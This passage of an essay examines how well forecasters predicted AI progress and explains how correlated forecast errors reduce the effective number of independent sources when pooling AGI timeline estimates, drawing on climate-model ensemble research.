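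| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution in September 2026 |

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median forecast of about 30 years for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one less than two years later. Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

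Company leaders were the exception. Todd found them slightly too optimistic, and someone who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well to listen to them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By September 2026, the site had settled five predictions and marked four as missed, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site collects the most prominent predictions, which are often the boldest, and its hit-or-miss grades don't distinguish a delay of a few months from one of decades. If Todd is right, averaging the leaders' dates with the superforecasters' would have cancelled part of both groups' errors.

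Todd's scoring is biased toward finding forecasts too low, because Todd scored the questions in October and several ran to the end of 2026. We can tell that such a forecast was too low as soon as AI passes it, but we can't tell that it was too high until the deadline. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue may still turn out too high. The early misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are real and large, but we can't count the misses in each direction until January.

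### The tournament's AI questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoids some of this problem because its organisers fixed the questions in 2022 and scored 38 of the 172 in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability each group had given to the AI advances that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
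| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but both groups gave probabilities that were too low every time. How much this counts against them depends on how closely the four results are connected. If the results were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If one fast-moving trend produced all four, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely result, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, so the four misses may be closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

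The same superforecasters and experts again erred in the same direction on climate technology, this time by expecting too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups' accuracy was nearly identical.

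### Forecasters who expected too much

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes how AI could reach superintelligence within about three years, and includes figures that readers can check against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% as more data came in, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging.

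AI progress could be slower than in *AI 2027* and still faster than Lifland expected. The scenario was closer to its authors' single most likely course of events than to their median. In it, AI takes over coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months and happen in December 2027, or in mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Both dates are earlier than Lifland's own median for the milestone, which was 2030.

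Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a larger group, 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Every question ran to the end of 2025 and the scoring came afterwards, so it could detect errors in either direction equally well.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
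|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and advancing technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

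These forecasters predicted the FrontierMath score almost exactly, while Todd, who was already more bullish than most of the LEAP panel, forecast a lower score for a year later. Evidently, not all AI forecasters made LEAP's error on that benchmark.

But the survey and *AI 2027* did make some of the same errors. Both were too high on SWE-bench Verified and on how much the public would worry about AI, and too low on revenue. *AI 2027* predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best system scored 74.5%. It also predicted that the biggest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. A general lean towards fast or slow progress would not produce this pattern. The two sets of forecasts seem to reflect similar views on each particular question.

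### Several forecasters surprised by the same models

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best AI system would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. By 5 March, Cotra had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the January forecast was much too conservative, and now guessed more than 100 hours. The mistake came from a forecaster who had placed third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

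The new guess may have overcorrected. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by METR's November update, the best systems could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, reaching 100 hours at that rate would take nearly five more months. METR had also added longer tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

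Other forecasters changed their minds because of the same models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes being surprised by Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, and again by Opus 4.6, even after allowing for the first surprise. Kokotajlo and colleagues included Opus 4.6 among their reasons for moving their dates earlier. The three accounts describe largely the same surprise, so a pooler who counts them as three separate failures of AI forecasting is double counting again.

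Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved together in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) shows them moving later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Its author treats other people's revisions as a reason to revise too, which would count whatever had prompted those revisions one more time.

### Estimating the correlation from resolved questions

Resolved questions can turn these impressions into a number, as long as two sources have answered the same ones. Let $x_{iq}$ be source $i$'s central forecast on question $q$, $\sigma_{iq}$ the standard deviation it stated, and $y_q$ the outcome. The standardized error is

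$$z_{iq} = \frac{x_{iq}-y_q}{\sigma_{iq}}$$

Dividing by the stated standard deviation puts percentages, dollars and years on one scale. For quantities that grow by multiplying, such as revenue, the pooler should take logarithms first. Todd blames some of the misses on overlooking this kind of growth. On a steady trend, a benchmark score that has risen from 2% to 4% may later rise from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%.

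The next step is to multiply the two sources' errors on each question and average the products. If both sources stated their uncertainty correctly, that average is the error correlation. Forecasters are often overconfident, so it is safer to divide by the typical size of each source's errors:

$$\hat\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_q z_{iq}z_{jq}}{\sqrt{\sum_q z_{iq}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_q z_{jq}^2}}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. A negative error means that the source expected too little.

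| Question | Error of source A | Error of source B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths benchmark | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Coding benchmark | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| Company revenue | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| Time horizon | −1.5 | −1.0 | 1.50 |
| Use of AI at work | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Average | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.75 |

The products add up to 3.75. The squared errors add up to 6 for A and 4.75 for B, so the estimate is $3.75/\sqrt{6\times4.75}$, or 0.70.

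A spreadsheet's correlation function would return 0.11 for the same two columns because it first subtracts each source's average error. Both sources were too low by almost one standard deviation on average, and their remaining errors were nearly unrelated. Someone who knew that both would be just as low next time could correct for it and treat them as nearly independent. Without that knowledge, they have to count the shared bias as shared error and use 0.70.

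The higher figure seems right for AGI dates, because forecasters haven't consistently erred in the same direction. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus that found weak, inconclusive signs of the opposite bias, with forecasters expecting faster progress than occurred.

The tournament's four AI results allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the two groups' errors. The estimate assumes that each probability in that table is the chance a group gave to a result at least that good, and that the forecasts followed bell curves. Under those assumptions, the results were 0.79, 0.67, 0.16 and 1.37 standard deviations above the experts' central forecasts, and 1.32, 1.46, 0.84 and 2.00 above the superforecasters'. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.97.

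That figure describes groups, and it would be a mistake to apply it to individuals. Averaging removes most of the individual errors and leaves the common one. If single forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the averages of two separate groups of $n$ have a correlation of

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/n}$$

If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the average errors of two groups of 40 forecasters have a correlation of 0.98. Someone pooling forecasts from LEAP's experts and its superforecasters should therefore expect a much higher correlation between the two groups' errors than someone pooling forecasts from two bloggers.

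Few questions are available, so the estimates are imprecise. If errors are normally distributed and the questions are unrelated, a correlation estimated at 0.70 from five questions could truly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.96. Thirty unrelated questions would narrow that range to between 0.46 and 0.85. AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so thirty of them would contain far less information than thirty unrelated questions.

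Most of the published scores can't go into the formula because different groups answered different questions. AI researchers gave a date for a mathematical breakthrough, the tournament's participants forecast benchmarks from 2022, and company leaders mostly answered no fixed question. LEAP is the best source of matching forecasts, since experts, superforecasters and the public all answer the same questions. Their median forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours. With medians that close, the three groups will have almost the same error whatever the final figure is.

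### From benchmarks to AGI dates

Shared evidence partly explains why forecasters were wrong together, though a high correlation alone doesn't show the reason. Todd and Cotra both say they were unsure whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older, slower one, and they hedged between the two. Caution may also have contributed, but the tournament's forecasts on climate technology suggest that forecasters aren't cautious about technology in general.

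Some of the surprises may also have been unforeseeable. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt did predict the breakthrough in mathematics in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". But people make so many public predictions about AI that somebody will be right about almost any surprise, so one correct prediction doesn't show that the breakthrough was foreseeable.

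The remedy for a shared error depends on its cause. If forecasters missed because they all relied on the same trend, a source with different evidence would help. If nobody could have foreseen the outcome, no extra source would have helped, and the pooler can only widen the range.

Correcting AGI dates in proportion to the errors on benchmarks may move them too far. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% after about a fifth of that time. Shortening the wait for AGI in the same proportion would move the LEAP experts' median from 2050 to about 2031. In August 2026 Kokotajlo made a much smaller correction of this kind, moving the forecast for automated coding one month earlier, partly because AI would reach that milestone in mid-2027 at 75% of the pace of *AI 2027*.

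The larger correction assumes that forecasters are right about how AGI depends on benchmark scores, but they could be wrong about that in the opposite direction. Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. If the companies' data are the better guide to AGI, everyone who extends METR's trend makes the same error of predicting AGI too early, even though the same people have kept underestimating the trend.

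Accuracy on short-range questions is also a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. In the tournament, short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

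## How many independent sources a pool contains and how wide it should be

AI forecasters' errors on scored questions appear to be positively correlated, although the correlation, ρ, can only be estimated roughly from those questions. A rough value is still enough to estimate the effective number of sources, which is the number of independent sources that would be as informative as the correlated ones. A pooler can use that number to work out how wide a range to put around a pooled AGI date.

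### The effective number and its limit

As in the model with one common signal, the average of $n$ equally correlated sources has variance $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$. The average of $k$ independent sources of the same quality would have variance $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal and solving for $k$ gives the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Clemen and Winkler derived this formula in 1985. As $n$ grows, the effective number rises towards $1/\rho$ and never passes it.

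| ρ | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At ρ = 0.5, averaging any number of sources reduces error variance no more than averaging two independent ones would. Half of each source's error variance is common to all of them, so averaging can remove only the other half, and averaging two independent sources also halves the variance. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explained geometrically why one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

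Correlations this high are common among experts. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In another study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were as correlated as their forecasts, the 13 people were worth 1.6 independent forecasters. The true number may be higher, because accurate forecasters agree when they are right, which makes their forecasts more correlated than their errors.

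Experts can be highly correlated even if they use different information. Broomell and Budescu model each expert's opinion as a weighted average of several indicators, plus noise, and find that the correlation between experts depends heavily on the correlation between the indicators. Suppose there are four indicators of AI progress, whose errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with one another. One forecaster averages two of them, and another averages the other two. Each average has an error variance of 0.75 and their covariance is 0.5, so the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.67 even though they share no indicators. The correlation would be only 0.5 if each had used a single, different indicator, because averaging reduces the error peculiar to each indicator but keeps the error they all share.

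### Ten forecasts of six years

Suppose ten sources each give a median of six years until AGI, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in the logarithm of the waiting time. Using the logarithm rules out dates in the past and allows a long tail of late ones. Each source then gives AGI about a two-thirds chance of arriving between 2.7 and 13.4 years from now, which is within a factor of 2.2 of the median.

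The sources agree, so the pooled median is also six years, and ρ affects only the width. The 90% range runs between

$$6\,e^{-1.645\times0.8/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}\quad\text{and}\quad 6\,e^{+1.645\times0.8/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

| Assumption | Effective number | 90% range, in years from now | Chance of AGI within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | 10 | 4.0 to 9.1 | 0.3% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.3 to 15.9 | 12% |
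| ρ = 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.8 to 19.8 | 17% |
| One source alone | 1 | 1.6 to 22.4 | 19% |

Someone who assumed independence would barely prepare for AGI arriving within three years, although at ρ = 0.5 the chance of that is about one in eight. Whether ρ is 0.5 or 0.8 matters much less than whether the forecasts are treated as independent. More forecasts of the same kind wouldn't help much, since at ρ = 0.5 even an unlimited number would only narrow the range to 2.4–15.2 years.

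### Clusters of similar sources

Real sources are not all equally correlated. If their variances are equal, and source $i$ has weight $w_i$, the effective number becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\rho_{ij}}$$

where $\rho_{ii}=1$. With equal weights, this is $n^2$ divided by the sum of all the entries in the correlation matrix.

Suppose five of the ten sources extend a trend in task lengths, three rely on AI companies' reports about their own research, and two use models of economic growth. Errors have a correlation of 0.8 within a cluster and 0.3 between clusters. The correlation matrix then has 10 entries of 1, 28 of 0.8 and 62 of 0.3, which add up to 51. The effective number of independent sources is 100/51, or about 1.96.

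Weighting the three clusters equally, instead of giving the largest one half the weight, barely changes the result. The effective number of independent sources rises only to 2.04, and the best possible weights also give 2.04. The 90% range moves from 2.3–15.4 years to 2.4–15.1 years.

Reweighting gains so little because most of the remaining error is common to all three clusters. The variance of the equally weighted average is 0.51 times that of a single source. Of this, 0.30 comes from the correlation that every pair of sources shares, which is the same whatever the weights are. Reweighting can reduce only the other 0.21, and it lowers that to 0.19.

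Most of the ten sources added very little. A pooler who kept one source from each cluster and dropped the other seven would still have an effective number of 1.88, compared with 2.04 for all ten with equal weights per cluster. Under the same weighting, an eleventh source would raise the number to only 2.05 if it joined the largest cluster, but to 2.22 if it formed a fourth cluster with a correlation of 0.3 to the rest. Broomell and Budescu describe a similar result from Hogarth (1978), who showed that adding experts who lower a group's average correlation can help more than adding those with the best individual records.

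Weighting by cluster affects the central date more than the precision of the forecast, as it did for the eight forecasters with one chart and the two with growth models. If the three clusters here had medians of 4, 8 and 16 years, weighting by cluster would move the pooled median from 6.5 years to 8 but wouldn't make the forecast much more precise.

### How climate scientists counted their models

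Climate scientists have a similar problem. International assessments often average the results of climate models built by different research groups, but the groups share methods and sometimes code. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models with the climate observed between 1979 and 1999. They used 35 quantities, including rainfall, wind and temperature, and calculated how similar the models' patterns of error were.

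One of their methods uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the models' total variation follows one particular pattern, and the patterns are uncorrelated with each other. The effective number is then

$$N_{\text{eig}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If the models are independent, every eigenvalue is 1 and the formula gives $n$. If they are identical, one eigenvalue is $n$ and the rest are zero, so it gives 1. Unequal correlations cause no difficulty. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to $n$, and their squares add up to the sum of the squared correlations, so the formula is the same as

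$$N_{\text{eig}}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_i\sum_j\rho_{ij}^2}$$

For the three clusters of AGI forecasts, the eigenvalue formula gives 100/33.5, or 2.99, compared with 1.96 for the average. The numbers differ because the eigenvalue formula squares the correlations, which makes moderate ones count for less. With equal correlations it gives $n/(1+(n-1)\rho^2)$, so at ρ = 0.5 its limit as $n$ grows is four sources instead of two. It measures how many different patterns the errors follow, which is useful for describing a set of models, but using it to set the width of a pooled AGI forecast would make the range too narrow.

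Pennell and Reichler found that the 24 models were equivalent to about 7.5 independent models by the eigenvalue method and 9 by another. A 25th model would have added 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent. But they calculated these figures after removing the error pattern the models shared. When they left it in, the eigenvalue method gave only three to four.

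The lower figure is the better comparison for AGI, because nobody can identify and remove the error that AGI forecasters share. If the 24 models were all equally correlated, a count of three to four would imply a ρ of about 0.5, and their average would be only about as accurate as the average of two independent models.

A direct test on temperature gave a similar result. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) compared averages of more and more models with observations. The average improved considerably up to about five models and hardly at all after ten. With 22 models, the error was two to three times what it would have been if the models were independent. Even an unlimited number of similar models would have left about half of a single model's typical error. Since the error of an average approaches $\sigma\sqrt\rho$ as models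 are added, this implies a ρ of about 0.25, so the average can be no more accurate than that of about four independent models.

Shared code probably makes climate models less independent of one another. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that most models in the newest generation at the time were closely tied to their predecessors, and that some also exchanged code with other models. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma et al., 2023) traced the ancestry of 167 models and sorted them into 12 main families, whose members often had similar climate properties.

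Closely related models explain only a small part of the dependence. Nine pairs of climate models in Pennell and Reichler's set had significantly correlated errors even after the error pattern common to all the models was removed, and each pair came from the same centre or shared code. Removing six models from these pairs raised the effective number of models by less than 10%. The models also had similar resolutions, numerical methods and simplifications, whoever built them. Likewise, a pooler should leave out an AGI forecast that merely repeats another, but shouldn't assume that the remaining forecasts are independent.

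Keeping only the most accurate sources can also make a pool less accurate. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, report that choosing climate models by performance without considering dependence can produce a worse average than choosing them at random. The same could happen with a pool of the AGI forecasters who have the best records on recent benchmarks, if they all extend the same trends.

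### What the formula assumes

The formula $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ treats each forecast as the true date plus an error with mean zero and the same variance for every source. If the sources differ in accuracy, the effective number of sources depends on which source's accuracy the pooler uses as the unit. A shared bias of unknown size has to count towards ρ, as it did for the scored questions, or the effective number will be too high.

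In *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, Annan and Hargreaves (2017) criticise effective counts of this kind. They consider the models' estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, which ran from 2.1 to 4.4 °C. Eight independent estimates would all fall on the same side of the truth in only one of $2^7 = 128$ cases. So if the models were worth eight independent ones, their range would have a 99% chance of containing the true value. Annan and Hargreaves find this confidence unrealistic because all the models share limitations.

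They are right that an effective number can't support a claim like that. It matches a correlated group to a smaller independent one only in the variance of the average, and the two groups can differ in other ways. For example, ten AGI sources with ρ = 0.5 have an effective number of just under two. Two independent sources would both be too early or both too late half the time, but the ten correlated ones would all miss on the same side only 18% of the time. At ρ = 0.5, the common error and the ten individual errors all have the same distribution. The ten sources are all too late only if the common error outweighs every individual error in the other direction, which has a 1 in 11 chance. They are equally likely to all be too early, so the total chance is 2 in 11.

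A deeper problem with treating forecasts as measurements is that the date of AGI depends partly on discoveries and decisions that nobody has made yet. Adding forecasters can't reduce the part of the uncertainty that comes from chance.

Suppose chance accounts for half of each source's variance of 0.64 in the ten-source example, and the source's own ignorance accounts for the other half. Even if the ten sources' knowledge is completely separate, averaging reduces only the second half, from 0.32 to 0.032. The total variance is then

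$$0.32+\frac{0.32}{10}=0.352$$

and the 90% range runs from 2.3 to 15.9 years, exactly as it did with ρ = 0.5. This is no coincidence. Every source's error is the gap between its forecast and the same actual date, so any luck in that date enters all ten errors. Abramowitz and colleagues describe the same effect in climate science, where even independent models should have an error correlation of 0.5 if the real climate varies by chance as much as the models do.

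Chance and shared evidence can both contribute to ρ. If the half of the errors that comes from ignorance also had a correlation of 0.5, the overall ρ would be 0.75, and the range would run from 1.9 to 19.1 years. An estimate of ρ from scored questions already includes chance, because it compares forecasts with outcomes. A pooler who guesses ρ from how much the forecasters' reading overlaps needs to add an allowance for chance.

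### The width of published pools

Many published AGI forecasts are already pools, and their width depends on how the publisher combined the individual forecasts. The next table applies each pooling method to the same ten sources. In the last column, five sources have a median of four years and five have a median of nine, which keeps the centre at six.

| Method | 90% range if all medians are 6 years | 90% range if medians are 4 and 9 years |
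|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.6 to 22.4 | 1.4 to 26.2 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.6 to 22.4 | 1.6 to 22.4 |
| Independence pool | 4.0 to 9.1 | 4.0 to 9.1 |
| Winkler's formula, ρ = 0.5 | 2.3 to 15.9 | 2.3 to 15.9 |

When the ten forecasts are identical and each source states its own uncertainty correctly, the linear and logarithmic pools are at least as wide as they need to be for any value of ρ. For the logarithmic pool, this is the guarantee behind covariance intersection. Widening a linear pool to correct for double counting is usually unnecessary, because the pool has not made that error.

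A linear pool has less room for error if its sources are overconfident. At ρ = 0.5, a pool of ten identical forecasts is wide enough as long as the sources' true errors are at most 1.35 times as large as stated. At ρ = 0.8, the limit falls to 1.10 times. Disagreement between sources raises this limit because it widens the pool.

In LEAP, 49% of the variation is within each expert's forecast and 51% is between experts, which allows a rough check of whether a pool is wide enough. A linear pool's variance includes both parts, which we can set to 100 in total. Disagreement reflects only the individual part of the experts' errors, and the common part would be $51\rho/(1-\rho)$. A linear pool of the panel would be wide enough if the common part is below 100, which requires ρ to be less than about 0.66. However, LEAP's dates for AGI are the experts' median answers to each question, which leave out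 most of the disagreement. A range built from these answers has a variance of about 49, so it is wide enough only if ρ is below about 0.49. Both thresholds would change if the split is different for AGI dates.

Epoch AI's old judgment-based pool shows that a logarithmic pool doesn't narrow just because it contains several sources. Its five forecasts had 80% ranges between 51 and 217 years wide. The pool's 80% range ran from 2025 to 2107, or 82 years, slightly wider than the range of the most heavily weighted source.

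*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, uses a large linear pool. In 2023 they asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They fitted a distribution to each of 1,714 people's answers and averaged the distributions, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Some of the pool's width comes from the wording of the question. The median was 34 years away for people who gave the probability for a fixed year, but only 17 years away for people who gave the year for a fixed probability. So even if a pool is wide enough, its width may not be a careful estimate of the uncertainty.

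Grace and colleagues also drew a 95% confidence interval around the pooled curve. They explain that it was narrower than in their 2022 survey because more people had answered, which made the estimate of the average researcher's view more precise. The researchers' predictions had not converged. If every AI researcher answered, the interval would shrink to almost nothing, but the date of AGI would be as uncertain as before. Knutti and colleagues make the same distinction for climate models. As the number of models grows, uncertainty about their central value shrinks, but the range in which one more model's projection might fall does not.

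Even when a pool is wide enough, readers can become overconfident by mistaking the confidence interval for the range of possible dates, or by looking only at the medians. Someone who sees ten medians between four and nine years may conclude that AGI is four to nine years away, but with five sources at each end and ρ = 0.5, the chance that it arrives in that period is only 51%.

Readers also combine pools that were never meant to be combined. Suppose a survey, a forecasting platform and a research group each publish a pooled forecast with a median of six years and a 90% range from 1.6 to 22.4 years. A reader who treats the three as independent in effect narrows the range to 2.8 to 12.8 years. But errors are much more strongly correlated between pooled forecasts than between individual ones. At the correlation of 0.98 calculated earlier for groups of 40 people, three pools are equivalent to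 only 1.01 independent sources, so the combined range should be almost as wide as that of a single pool.
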